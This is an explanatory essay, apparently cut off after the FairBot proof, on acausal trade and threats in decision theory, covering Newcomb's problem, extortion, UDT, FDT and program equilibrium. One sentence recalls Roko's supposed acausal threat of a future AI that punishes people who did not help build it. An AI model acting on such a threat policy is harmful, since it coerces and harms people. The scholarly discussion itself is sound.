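# Acausal Trade and Acausal Retaliation: Should an Agent Act on a Policy Others May Infer?

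## What does it mean to trade or threaten without contact?

Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who never make contact. Each does something that benefits the other because it infers that the other does likewise. Neither can check that the other did its part, and in the extreme case neither has any direct evidence that the other exists. An acausal threat relies on the same sort of inference. The threatener has an unannounced policy of harming those who do not comply, which is meant to influence a target who infers it. In retaliation, one party harms another in response to something the other did or failed to do, and makes itself worse off by doing so.

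The subject belongs to decision theory, the study of what a rational agent should choose, where an "agent" can be a person, a government or a computer program. The article *Acausal Trade*, on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this literature first appeared, gives a toy example. One agent values only time and another values only space, and each might be running in a universe rich in either. In a universe with plenty of space but little time, the agent that values time can do little for itself but a great deal for the other. If each agent uses the resource it doesn't value to further the other's goal, both do better on average across the universes they might be in. Either agent could try to skip the favour and still receive one, but whether that works depends on how accurately the other can infer what it really does.

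### Policies, and how others infer them

A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might observe. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) defines it as a map from observations to actions. For example, a shopkeeper may or may not get a demand for protection money, and can pay or not pay. Two possible observations and two possible actions make four policies. "Pay if they ask" and "never pay" lead to the same conduct when nobody asks. They differ only if someone does ask, which may never happen, but a racketeer choosing a victim would most like to know which of the two the shopkeeper follows.

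An outsider can learn an agent's policy in three ways. One is to read the agent's code, if it is a program, and deduce what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent dealing with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. The agent's policy affects how they treat it even though one prediction in ten is wrong.

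An outsider can also simulate the agent by running a model of it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) allow the model to be anything from a mental picture to notes on scratch paper to a full computer simulation. They compare an agent and its model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but someone who reads 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number. A glitch in either calculator makes this inference less certain but does not rule it out.

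The remaining way is to reason about agents of a given kind, without access to the individual. People constantly predict what strangers will do by asking what they would do themselves, because strangers share most of their goals, constraints and mental habits. According to the wiki article, it may be enough to know only that the other agent is probably a powerful optimizer with a certain utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is for it) and some use for resources. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) applies such reasoning to civilizations elsewhere in a large universe or multiverse.

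Reasoning about an agent from its kind applies most widely but has the least evidence behind it. A commenter on the March 2026 LessWrong post *Who's afraid of acausal trades* objects that stories about two distant agents modelling each other are misleading, because neither has a description of the other to model. The commenter argues that the possible partners outnumber the atoms in the visible universe, and that even a superintelligence could not predict the specific decisions of so many. This objection does not apply when one agent has the other's source code, but it is a serious objection to bargains with distant, unknown minds. Anyone who defends such bargains has to explain how a rough guess about a whole class of agents can stand in for knowledge of one.

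### Two ways to weigh an act

The two standard decision theories disagree about how an agent should take into account the knowledge that others are predicting it. Both tell the agent to maximize expected utility, the average value of an act's possible results weighted by their probabilities. They differ over which probabilities to use when an act is correlated with a state of the world that it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. Getting heads on one toss is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but does not cause it to.

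Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news to learn it had chosen:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation:

EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A & S)

In both formulas, A is the act, S ranges over the possible states of the world, and U(A & S) is the utility of doing A when S holds. P(S | A) is the conditional probability of S given that the agent does A. A > S stands for the subjunctive conditional "if the agent were to do A, S would hold". When the agent's choice of act doesn't influence the state, P(A > S) equals P(S) for every act. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed the second formula in a 1972 letter, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed and published the idea in 1978.

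The choice of formula usually makes no difference. A student deciding whether to study for an exam should study under either one, since studying raises the chance of passing both causally and evidentially. The formulas can lead to different choices when an act correlates with something it does not cause, as often happens when a predictor is involved.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

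Let q be the predictor's accuracy, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. An agent using EDT then works out:

- One box: q × 1,000,000
- Two boxes: (1 − q) × 1,001,000 + q × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000q exceeds 1,001,000, which means when q exceeds 0.5005. The predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss because the million is so large next to the thousand. At 99% accuracy, the figure that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two.

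An agent using CDT reasons that the contents of the opaque box are already settled. If p is the probability that the box contains the million, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the agent's choice.

People who favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem point out that one-boxers end up rich. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem is an odd case that rewards irrationality, and that an agent who leaves the thousand behind still gives up money it could have taken. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a softer reply, in which a causal theorist can grant that a rational person who expected the problem would cultivate a disposition to take one box, but holds that the act itself is irrational when the moment comes. Both camps can then agree that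 the one-boxing policy is worth having in advance, and they disagree only about whether to act on it. Under two newer theories, updateless decision theory and functional decision theory, the agent should act on it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Trade needs two parties with something at stake, whereas Newcomb's predictor wants nothing for itself. The simplest model of such a situation is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose simultaneously without communicating. Each entry below gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

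| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| Defect | 15, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating here is a favour to the other player. A player who switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 and gives the other 14 if the other defects, or loses 5 and gives the other 10 if the other cooperates. Both players would rather exchange favours than do none, but each would rather receive a favour without returning it.

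An agent using CDT treats the other player's choice as fixed, with probability p of being "cooperate". Cooperating is worth 10p. Defecting is worth 15p + 1 × (1 − p), or 14p + 1, which is higher for every value of p. So the agent defects, and two such agents get 1 each.

Now suppose the players are psychological twins who know that they reason alike. Their decisions are correlated, meaning that they match with probability r although neither causes the other. By EDT's formula, cooperating is worth 10r and defecting is worth r + 15 × (1 − r), or 15 − 14r, so cooperating wins once r exceeds 0.625. This threshold is higher than in Newcomb's problem because the gain from defecting is large relative to the reward for mutual cooperation. Soares and Fallenstein mention 90% similarity when they argue that an opponent needn't be a perfect copy. At that level, cooperating is worth 9 and defecting is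 worth 2.4.

The philosopher David Lewis observed in 1979 that the twin version of the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem for each player, with the other twin's choice in place of the opaque box. Causal decision theorists accept the parallel and recommend defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls cooperation there "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign the other twin will cooperate but does not cause them to.

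It also matters whether the players will interact after the choice. A separate forum post, also titled *Acausal Trade*, contrasts playing against a copy of oneself in the next room with playing against a copy in the next universe. The player will deal with the copy next door again, but never with the copy in another universe. In that second case, neither side can rely on reputation or later punishment to keep the other honest, so the deal depends only on the match between their decisions.

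The idea grew out of this game. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "superrationality" for players who cooperate because they expect one another to reason the same way, and he tested the idea on a group of friends. In a 2006 book, Gary Drescher developed it for agents similar enough that each can treat its own behaviour as evidence about the other's. From about 2009 the discussion moved online, largely to LessWrong, where Wei Dai posted his updateless decision theory that year. In 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument there about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to build it, which became the best-known supposed acausal threat. Fox (2012) wrote *Acausal trade*, the LessWrong wiki's article on the subject. The current version drops Drescher's requirement of similarity. The two traders may have different goals and designs, and may have to estimate the probability that the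 other exists.

### Trade, extortion and retaliation

A prisoner's dilemma involves favours but no threats. To tell the two apart, we need a baseline, or default outcome, which is what each side would have done without trying to influence the other. Tobias Baumann's essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* uses a baseline of this kind to define three relations between agents.

In a trade, both sides change what they do so that both end up better off than the default, as when two neighbours take turns driving their children to school. In extortion, one side threatens to make the other worse off than the default unless it hands something over, as when a racketeer threatens to smash a shopkeeper's window unless the shopkeeper pays him. Carrying out the threat usually leaves the threatener worse off too. Retaliation also leaves both sides worse off, but it is a response to an uncooperative or harmful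 act by the other side. A shopkeeper retaliates when he takes a shoplifter to court over goods worth less than the lawyer's bill.

In Baumann's main example of extortion, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Default, no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
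| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses, Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Alice is $1,500 better off and Bob $9,000 better off in the row where Bob pays than in the row where Alice presses, so from these two rows alone the payment looks like any other mutually profitable deal. Baumann argues that extortion in general is equivalent, in its payoffs, to bargaining over gains from trade. Only the default row shows that the threat leaves Bob $1,000 worse off.

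The post *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes the same structure as a list of conditions, which Alice meets. Surrender is the extorter's best outcome ($11,000) and leaves the victim worse off than the default ($9,000 against $10,000). Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than either the default or backing down ($9,500 against $10,000). This last condition makes threats puzzling because, once Bob has refused, pressing the button gains Alice nothing and costs her $500. If this is their only encounter, her threat makes sense only as part of a policy that she expects to affect what Bob does.

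The baseline can be hard to define. Baumann calls the notion vague, and suggests "what you would have done if you were just maximizing your own utility" as one possible reading. On that reading, he points out, laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency are technically extortion. A pure egoist would by default walk past, and the law threatens him with something worse than that default unless he gives up his time. Few people see such laws as extortion, and Baumann thinks this is because people judge these practices by their general effects. Most agents are worse off in a world where extortion is possible, whereas the possibility of retaliation can keep people cooperating and leave most of them better off. That seems to explain why the words carry moral judgment, but it also means that calling something "retaliation" or "extortion" doesn't show whether the policy behind it is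 wise.

Alice's threat becomes acausal if she says nothing but Bob works out, from what he knows of her, that she presses the button on anyone who has not already sent $1,000. He is in the same position as before, except that he has inferred the demand himself. The harm is still physical, so Alice needs a working button or some other way to damage something Bob cares about. If she has neither, Bob has nothing to fear from her policy, however well he understands it.

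### Being inferred, and inferring

It is easy to confuse the question of whether an agent should choose its policy because others may infer it with the question of whether it should respond to a policy it infers in others.

Newcomb's problem raises only the question about one's own policy, since the predictor's rule is given. A story in *Who's afraid of acausal trades* raises only the question about responding. A student of history finds evidence of an ancient civilization that valued apples in particular places and would give to charity in return. She concludes that its descendants probably survive and would still send fifty dollars to her favourite charity if she left an apple in the right spot, so she leaves one. She is responding to a policy she inferred, without anyone needing to infer hers.

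One commenter thought this made things too easy, because the descendants in the story will presumably look for the apple, so the apple causes the donation. Suppose instead that they cannot look, and donate if they think she is the sort of person who leaves apples. Then what she does with this particular apple doesn't affect whether they donate, and she might as well eat it, unless their guess about her somehow depends on what she actually does. So for trade with no contact in either direction, responding to the other side's policy makes sense only if the other side's inference tracks one's own policy.

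With threats, the two questions can have opposite answers. If Bob thinks that people like Alice can infer his policy, he has a reason to adopt "never pay", which means refusing to respond to whatever he infers about her. Alice can reason the same way and adopt "always press", hoping that Bob infers it and pays. Perfect knowledge on both sides does not obviously settle who gives in. Baumann considers agents who can read each other's source code and simulate each other exactly. The threatener might give up on a target who will not pay, or the target might pay a threatener who has verifiably committed to carrying out the threat, and Baumann finds the two outcomes equally plausible.

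## Why choose a policy instead of an act?

If others can predict an agent, it gains by having a policy that they respond to favorably. As in Newcomb's problem, the dispute is about what the agent should do once the others have made their predictions and it would get more by departing from its policy. People who think the agent should still follow the policy often begin with a case where the other party is an exact copy of the agent.

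### Playing against an exact copy

Soares and Fallenstein describe two identical, deterministic agents in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each knows that the other is identical. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. An agent using CDT treats the copy's choice as fixed and defects, as it would against anyone. The copy does the same, so each gets 1.

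That reasoning gives weight to outcomes that cannot occur. Two copies of a deterministic program produce the same output from the same input, so the payoffs of 3 and 0 are impossible and the choice is between 2 and 1. Even a purely selfish agent prefers 2, so it has a reason to cooperate.

A programmer who can rewrite only one of two copied agents should make it defect, but a programmer who writes the code that both will run should make them cooperate. An agent that chooses a policy reasons like the second programmer, because its copy will reach the same conclusion it does.

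### Paying after the rescue

The agent facing its copy doesn't know what the copy has done. In a case that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, the agent knows that it has already received its side of the bargain. It is dying in the desert when a driver offers it a lift to the city, on condition that it withdraws $1,000 there and hands the money over. She has no way to enforce this, but she can tell with accuracy q whether the agent really would pay. Being rescued is worth $1,000,000 to the agent. If we count death in the desert as zero, the two possible policies are worth:

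- Pay in the city: q × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = 999,000q
- Keep the money: (1 − q) × 1,000,000

Paying is the better policy when 1,999,000q exceeds 1,000,000, or when q is above about 0.5003. At the 99% accuracy that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, the policy of paying is worth $989,010 and the policy of not paying is worth $10,000.

Once the agent is in the city, it will live whether or not it pays, and paying only costs it $1,000. An agent using CDT therefore keeps the money. So does an agent using EDT, because it already knows that it was rescued and would learn nothing good by paying. Either agent can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves it there. EDT recommended cooperating with the twin and taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but it fails here because, like CDT, it evaluates the act given what the agent has already observed.

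Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the hitchhiker case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts in the million only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because refusing to pay the driver feels like betraying someone who saved your life, and they put little trust in intuitions that shift with the framing. That is fair, but it also makes our sympathy for the honest hitchhiker weak evidence for paying.

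Their main argument is that agents who would leave the $1,000 get better results, because they almost always find a full box. Agents using CDT or EDT would bind themselves to leave it if they had the chance beforehand, and an agent using EDT would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what the boxes hold. Binding takes foresight and sometimes money, but an agent that simply acts as it would have bound itself to act gets the same benefit without needing either.

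### Paying for a prize that never came

The hitchhiker who pays has at least been rescued, but in counterfactual mugging the agent who pays gets nothing in return. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid her $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, so she explains these rules and asks for the $100.

Before the toss, if the predictor is always right, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If the predictor is right with probability q, paying is worth 5,000q − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000 × (1 − q), so paying is the better policy when q exceeds 0.505. Once the coin has landed tails, an agent that pays the $100 gets nothing in return. It pays for the sake of a prize that it knows it could have won only if the coin had landed heads.

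Someone might pay the driver out of gratitude or to keep a promise, but neither motive applies to the mugger. The only reason to pay the mugger is that paying was the best policy before the coin toss. Some acausal trades require the same kind of sacrifice. An agent that values time but finds itself in a universe rich in space is supposed to do a favour for an agent that values space, because of what the first agent would have gained if it had been in a different universe.

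### Two theories on which the agent pays

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent scores every available policy π with the probabilities it had before observing anything:

π* = the π that maximizes Σ P(o, if the agent's algorithm outputs π) × U(o)

Here o ranges over the possible outcomes. If the agent then observes x, it takes π*(x), the action the chosen policy prescribes for x. The observation determines which of the policy's actions the agent takes, but it doesn't change any policy's score.

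An updateless agent normally still uses what it learns, although choosing a policy in advance can sound like ignoring evidence. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) describes someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones but, after tasting both, prefers hummus. He argues that judging by the earlier probabilities would mean choosing avocado. Abram Demski, who had defended the approach in comments on MacAskill's draft, replied that the best policy in advance was "eat whichever I turn out to like", which leads to hummus. An updateless agent acts differently from an ordinary one only if someone else's behavior depends on what it would do after a given observation.

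Functional decision theory (FDT) is a close relative. Yudkowsky and Soares define it by the formula

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximizes E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

where P is the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is its observation and E[V] is the expected value of the outcome. The "do" operation sets one variable by hand, recalculates everything that depends on it, and leaves the rest alone. Under CDT, the agent applies the same operation to its physical act, which leaves the predictor's forecast untouched. Under FDT, it applies the operation to the output of its decision procedure. The forecast depends on that output too, so it changes along with the act. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, presented the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*, along with a case where they argue that the best act is one that another act beats on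 causal grounds.

An agent using FDT ignores some correlations. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An agent using EDT may refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. An agent using FDT smokes, since the lesion does not depend on the output of its decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with a test that a causal theorist can accept. Before the prediction is made, an agent using CDT would accept a binding commitment to take a single box, because the commitment makes it likely to win a million dollars. But it would reject a binding commitment not to smoke, even before the cancer spreads, because that commitment would not improve its health.

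UDT selects a complete policy, whereas FDT, as the formula defines it, selects one output for the observation the agent made. The difference matters when outputs for different observations have to be coordinated. Suppose two copies of an agent get tickets numbered 1 and 2, and each presses A or B. They win only if they press different buttons. The copy with ticket 1 can't tell which button is better without knowing what the code does with ticket 2. The policy "A on ticket 1, B on ticket 2" settles both choices at once. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer to formalize FDT with policies, and that the change makes no difference to the cases in their paper. Under both theories, the agent pays the driver and the mugger.

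Both theories are also unfinished. UDT requires an agent to choose its policy "before observing anything", which is clear enough for a coin toss. But if the mugger uses the millionth digit of pi, an agent that can calculate the digit may never have needed to be uncertain about it, so UDT needs a rule for how much arithmetic the agent should treat as unknown. Deciding before learning can also leave an agent worse off when other agents do the same. FDT depends on the graph G, and nobody has a general method for drawing it.

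### What if a computation had a different output?

To compare its options, the agent has to ask what would happen if its decision procedure gave each possible output. But a deterministic procedure gives only one output for a given input, so the alternatives are logically impossible, just as 6288 + 1048 cannot equal anything but 7336. An agent using CDT can imagine its hand moving differently without changing arithmetic, but an agent using FDT or UDT has to imagine a different mathematical result and work out what else would change, which is known as the problem of logical counterfactuals.

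Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem of how an agent should reason about choices it cannot logically make perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, but they think it is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. The comparison is imperfect because mathematicians don't know which of the two is impossible, whereas an agent that has worked out its own decision knows it won't choose the alternatives.

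Soares and Fallenstein describe a way to do without the graph. A program lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it searches for a proof that the outcome follows if its algorithm outputs some particular policy. It adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof. In the copy dilemma, the program would find no proof that any policy yields 3, then a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it would cooperate. Nobody would have to tell it where its copy is, because the proof would show that the copy cooperates too.

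The method can give wrong answers because anything follows from a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs Low in a game that pays 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. The program provably never outputs Medium, so the statement "if it outputs Medium, it gets 3" is also provable, and the method may pick Medium as the best option. A program that uses the method on itself avoids this problem, because if it proved that it would not choose a policy, it could then choose that policy and contradict the proof. But the method also requires an unlimited ability to check whether proofs exist, and it fails when outcomes depend on chance. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that no satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals exists.

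Demski argued in reply to MacAskill that CDT faces this problem too, because physics is mathematics. Another commenter objected that we can say what would happen if a physical system's state were different without supposing that any mathematics is different, and Demski withdrew the argument as it stood. So the gap counts against FDT and UDT in particular. It matters least for exact copies, since any sensible account would have both outputs change together. It matters more for agents that only resemble each other, and most trade without contact would be between such agents.

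### Do these cases reward irrationality?

Causal theorists can answer the desert case as they answer Newcomb's problem, by saying that the driver rewards people for being disposed to act irrationally. One can rig a case against any theory. In the LessWrong post *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a critic imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who rewards only people who always pick the option that comes first alphabetically.

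They reply that such cases are unfair because they reward or punish an agent for how it decides. The driver only cares what the agent will do, so anyone who predictably pays gets the lift, whether they pay out of habit, honour or decision theory. I think this is the right distinction for parties who want something from each other, since a trading partner normally cares about what an agent does and not how it decides.

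MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never define the class of fair problems. Under his own proposal, global CDT, it is right to be the sort of person who pays and also right to keep the money once in the city. This resembles the softer causal reply to Newcomb's problem. Demski replies that the best policy should consist of the best acts, and that a theory can't claim to guide agents if it recommends that they replace it with another. Both sides would raise a child or write a program to pay the driver, so they disagree partly about which things to call "rational". *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the debate an impasse and suggests reading theories like FDT as being about commitment.

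### Binding oneself too late

An agent using CDT can bind itself in advance, but Soares and Fallenstein show why it would often still do worse than an agent that chooses a policy. Suppose a CDT agent has a chance to rewrite itself before someone copies it. Each copy then gets another chance to rewrite itself, and the copies play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Before the copying, the agent sees that rewriting itself to cooperate will cause both copies to cooperate, so it rewrites itself. If it misses that chance, neither copy will rewrite itself later, because each regards the other's choice as causally independent of its own.

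An agent using CDT would generally bind itself to do well against predictions made after the binding, but it would see no point in doing so for predictions based on earlier information, such as a copy of its original source code. This limits CDT's usefulness in acausal trade, where a distant party may have drawn its conclusions before the agent existed or had thought about decision theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares report that the causal theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce both regard this inconsistency over time as rational. Their view is defensible because the agent's situation does change. A commitment made on Monday may cause a prediction on Tuesday, but the same commitment made on Wednesday cannot. However, they must accept that an agent's prospects can depend on whether it happened to think of committing itself before the prediction.

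### Knowing that the policy has failed

In MacAskill's best-known counterexample, an agent must die to keep to a policy. The agent has to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if it takes that box, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right, and the agent can see the bomb. Nobody else is left in the universe, so the choice has no further consequences.

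Under FDT, the agent takes Left. MacAskill thinks this breaks a minimal rule he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of each act's payoff should take the act with the highest one. Evaluated in advance, though, the policy of taking Left carries a 10⁻²⁴ probability of a painful death, while the policy of taking Right costs $100 almost every time. Left is the better policy unless the agent would give up more than about 10²⁶ dollars to avoid burning. Demski compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then calls the bet irrational.

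The comparison leaves out the important fact that the agent can still take Right, whereas the gambler can't take back the bet. But this difference may not settle the matter, because Guaranteed Payoffs also implies that the hitchhiker shouldn't pay. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that their account is wrong, and he has also objected to what it implies about blackmail.

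Another commenter on MacAskill's post finds a version of the argument that does work against UDT. If the predictor's simulation also saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real person. Someone who cares only about whoever is making this choice should take Right, since the simulation ends either way and the real person would burn if they took Left. UDT can't represent that preference, because its utility function scores whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". The commenter thinks many humans have such selfish values, though a designer needn't build them into an AI.

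### Which agents run the same procedure?

MacAskill also argues that nothing in two machines determines whether they run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the two calculators compute different things, but if it means "positive", they compute the same thing in different notation. If MacAskill is right, nothing determines whether a predictor has run the agent's procedure either, so FDT does not specify what the agent should do.

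Demski concedes this is a serious obstacle, but he thinks we need facts about computation anyway, for instance to say which physical systems can suffer. That reply will persuade only people who already think minds are computations.

A related objection bears more directly on trade with strangers. A predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two can do better than chance without representing anyone's reasoning. MacAskill argues that, on the most natural reading of FDT, this is a mere statistical regularity like the lesion, so the agent should take both boxes. Demski suggests that a shared cause, such as a fairy tale that some Scots heard as children, might link one Scot's choice to others'. But he grants that the link would be weak, and he isn't sure that an agent should take one box against such a crude predictor.

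Distant, unknown parties can predict an agent only by reasoning from what kind of agent it is. If they know only how agents of that kind usually behave, as someone might know how Scots behave, FDT gives the agent no reason to cooperate with them. The case for cooperation requires them to model how such agents reason. MacAskill adds that there is no sharp line between knowing how agents behave and modeling how they reason, so a tiny change in the predictor could flip FDT's advice. Demski answers that advice always flips at some point when one option gradually overtakes another, including under CDT. That seems right, but it doesn't settle where the line falls.

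### Why not rely on correlation alone?

EDT avoids these puzzles because the agent needs only the probability of each outcome given its act. But EDT can lead an agent to pay for good news that changes nothing, as *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) shows with the following case. John's captors toss a fair coin and will free him if it lands heads or torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that matches the coin with 90% probability, green for heads and red for tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later light is also red. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he always makes the same decision when he sees red. He now sees red and must decide whether to pay.

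If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he faces torture. If he pays, he may be in the second round after seeing red in the first, in which case his confidence should still be 90%, or after seeing green, in which case it should be 50%. Overall, his confidence if he pays should be between 50% and 90%. Paying is therefore evidence that he is less likely to face torture, so an agent using EDT pays. But paying has no effect on the coin, so agents using CDT or FDT keep the dollar.

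Defenders of EDT can dispute the probabilities. On one contested view of evidence, John learns only that he sees red at least once, so paying gives him no evidence of a better outcome. They can also require that an act still look best after the agent knows it has chosen that act, and this requirement would plausibly stop John from paying. Isaacs and Levinstein are sceptical of the requirement because it sometimes forbids every option.

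If their case stands, a correlation between two agents' decisions is not enough to justify cooperating, and we need an account of which correlations do justify it. Isaacs and Levinstein note that FDT uses the same formula as CDT and changes only which facts the agent treats as beyond its influence. So FDT, whatever its other faults, doesn't recommend acting merely to get evidence of a good outcome.

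### Treating the policy as a cause

Another option is to keep CDT's view that only causal influence counts, but apply it to policies. Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, develops such a policy-based causal decision theory. Barnett wants the agent to take predictors and simulators into account when it chooses, because they base what they do on how the agent would act in a given situation. As with UDT, the agent sometimes has to disregard what it has observed. Barnett argues that this is an advantage when the agent needs to give others reliable assurances, as the hitchhiker does.

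Comparing policies by their causal effects is attractive because causal influence is much better understood than dependence on a mathematical function. But it is hard to say when a policy exists. Soares and Fallenstein warn that an agent that compares policies this way still goes wrong if a predictor uses an old copy of its code, because nothing the agent decides now affects the copy. Barnett treats what a policy is and when it exists as questions the theory has to answer. An obvious answer to the second is that the policy exists early enough to cause both the copy and the agent's later acts.

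A causal theory of policies would cover a driver who reads the agent's face, a predictor who has studied the agent, and a programmer who holds its source code. It is harder to see how the theory could cover two civilizations that independently arrive at the same way of reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a match to humans and aliens each discovering arithmetic, where the agreement needs no causal link. The theory seems to give neither civilization a reason to cooperate, unless some common cause led both to reason that way.

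## How can agents that read each other's programs cooperate?

Two civilizations that never meet can only guess whether they reason alike, but two programs can do better if each has the other's source code. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program instead of picking a move. Each program reads the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. Such a program is a policy, with the opponent's source code as its observation.

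*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the standard solution for these games. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, each able to read the others, from which no player gains by submitting a different program. This setting poses no problem for CDT, because the opponent's program reads the agent's program before acting. The agent's choice of program therefore causally affects what the opponent does, unlike its move against a twin.

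Reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than to defect too, so two such programs are also in equilibrium.

### Cooperating with an identical text

Tennenholtz's cooperative program cooperates if the two programs' texts are identical and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier (10 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 15 and 0 if only one defects), two players who both submit it get 10 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The economist Preston McAfee had described a program like this in 1984. Later writers call it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its clique of exact copies.

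CliqueBot works for people who can agree on a text beforehand, but it is very fragile. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld points out that two CliqueBots defect against each other if one has an extra space, or if one uses "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" and the other uses "if the programs match, cooperate, otherwise defect". Looser tests of the text can lead a program to cooperate with one that defects. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words, and the winner, as he remembers it, contained the right words and defected anyway.

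Parties who never make contact can't agree on a shared program text, so they need programs that respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. Running the opponent's program and copying its move doesn't work if both players submit such programs, because each program runs the other endlessly and neither produces a move.

### Cooperating on a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that tries to prove what its opponent will do instead of running it. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express facts about programs encoded as numbers. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program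 that defects against it.

It is harder to see what FairBot does against itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. A result in logic called Löb's theorem settles the matter. If □P stands for "PA proves P", the theorem is:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The condition is harder to meet than it seems, because PA cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, even though we expect this to hold. If PA could prove □P → P for an obviously false P, such as 0 = 1, it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P.

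Now let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. If P has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. PA can establish this just from FairBot's code, so PA proves □P → P.
2. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
3. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

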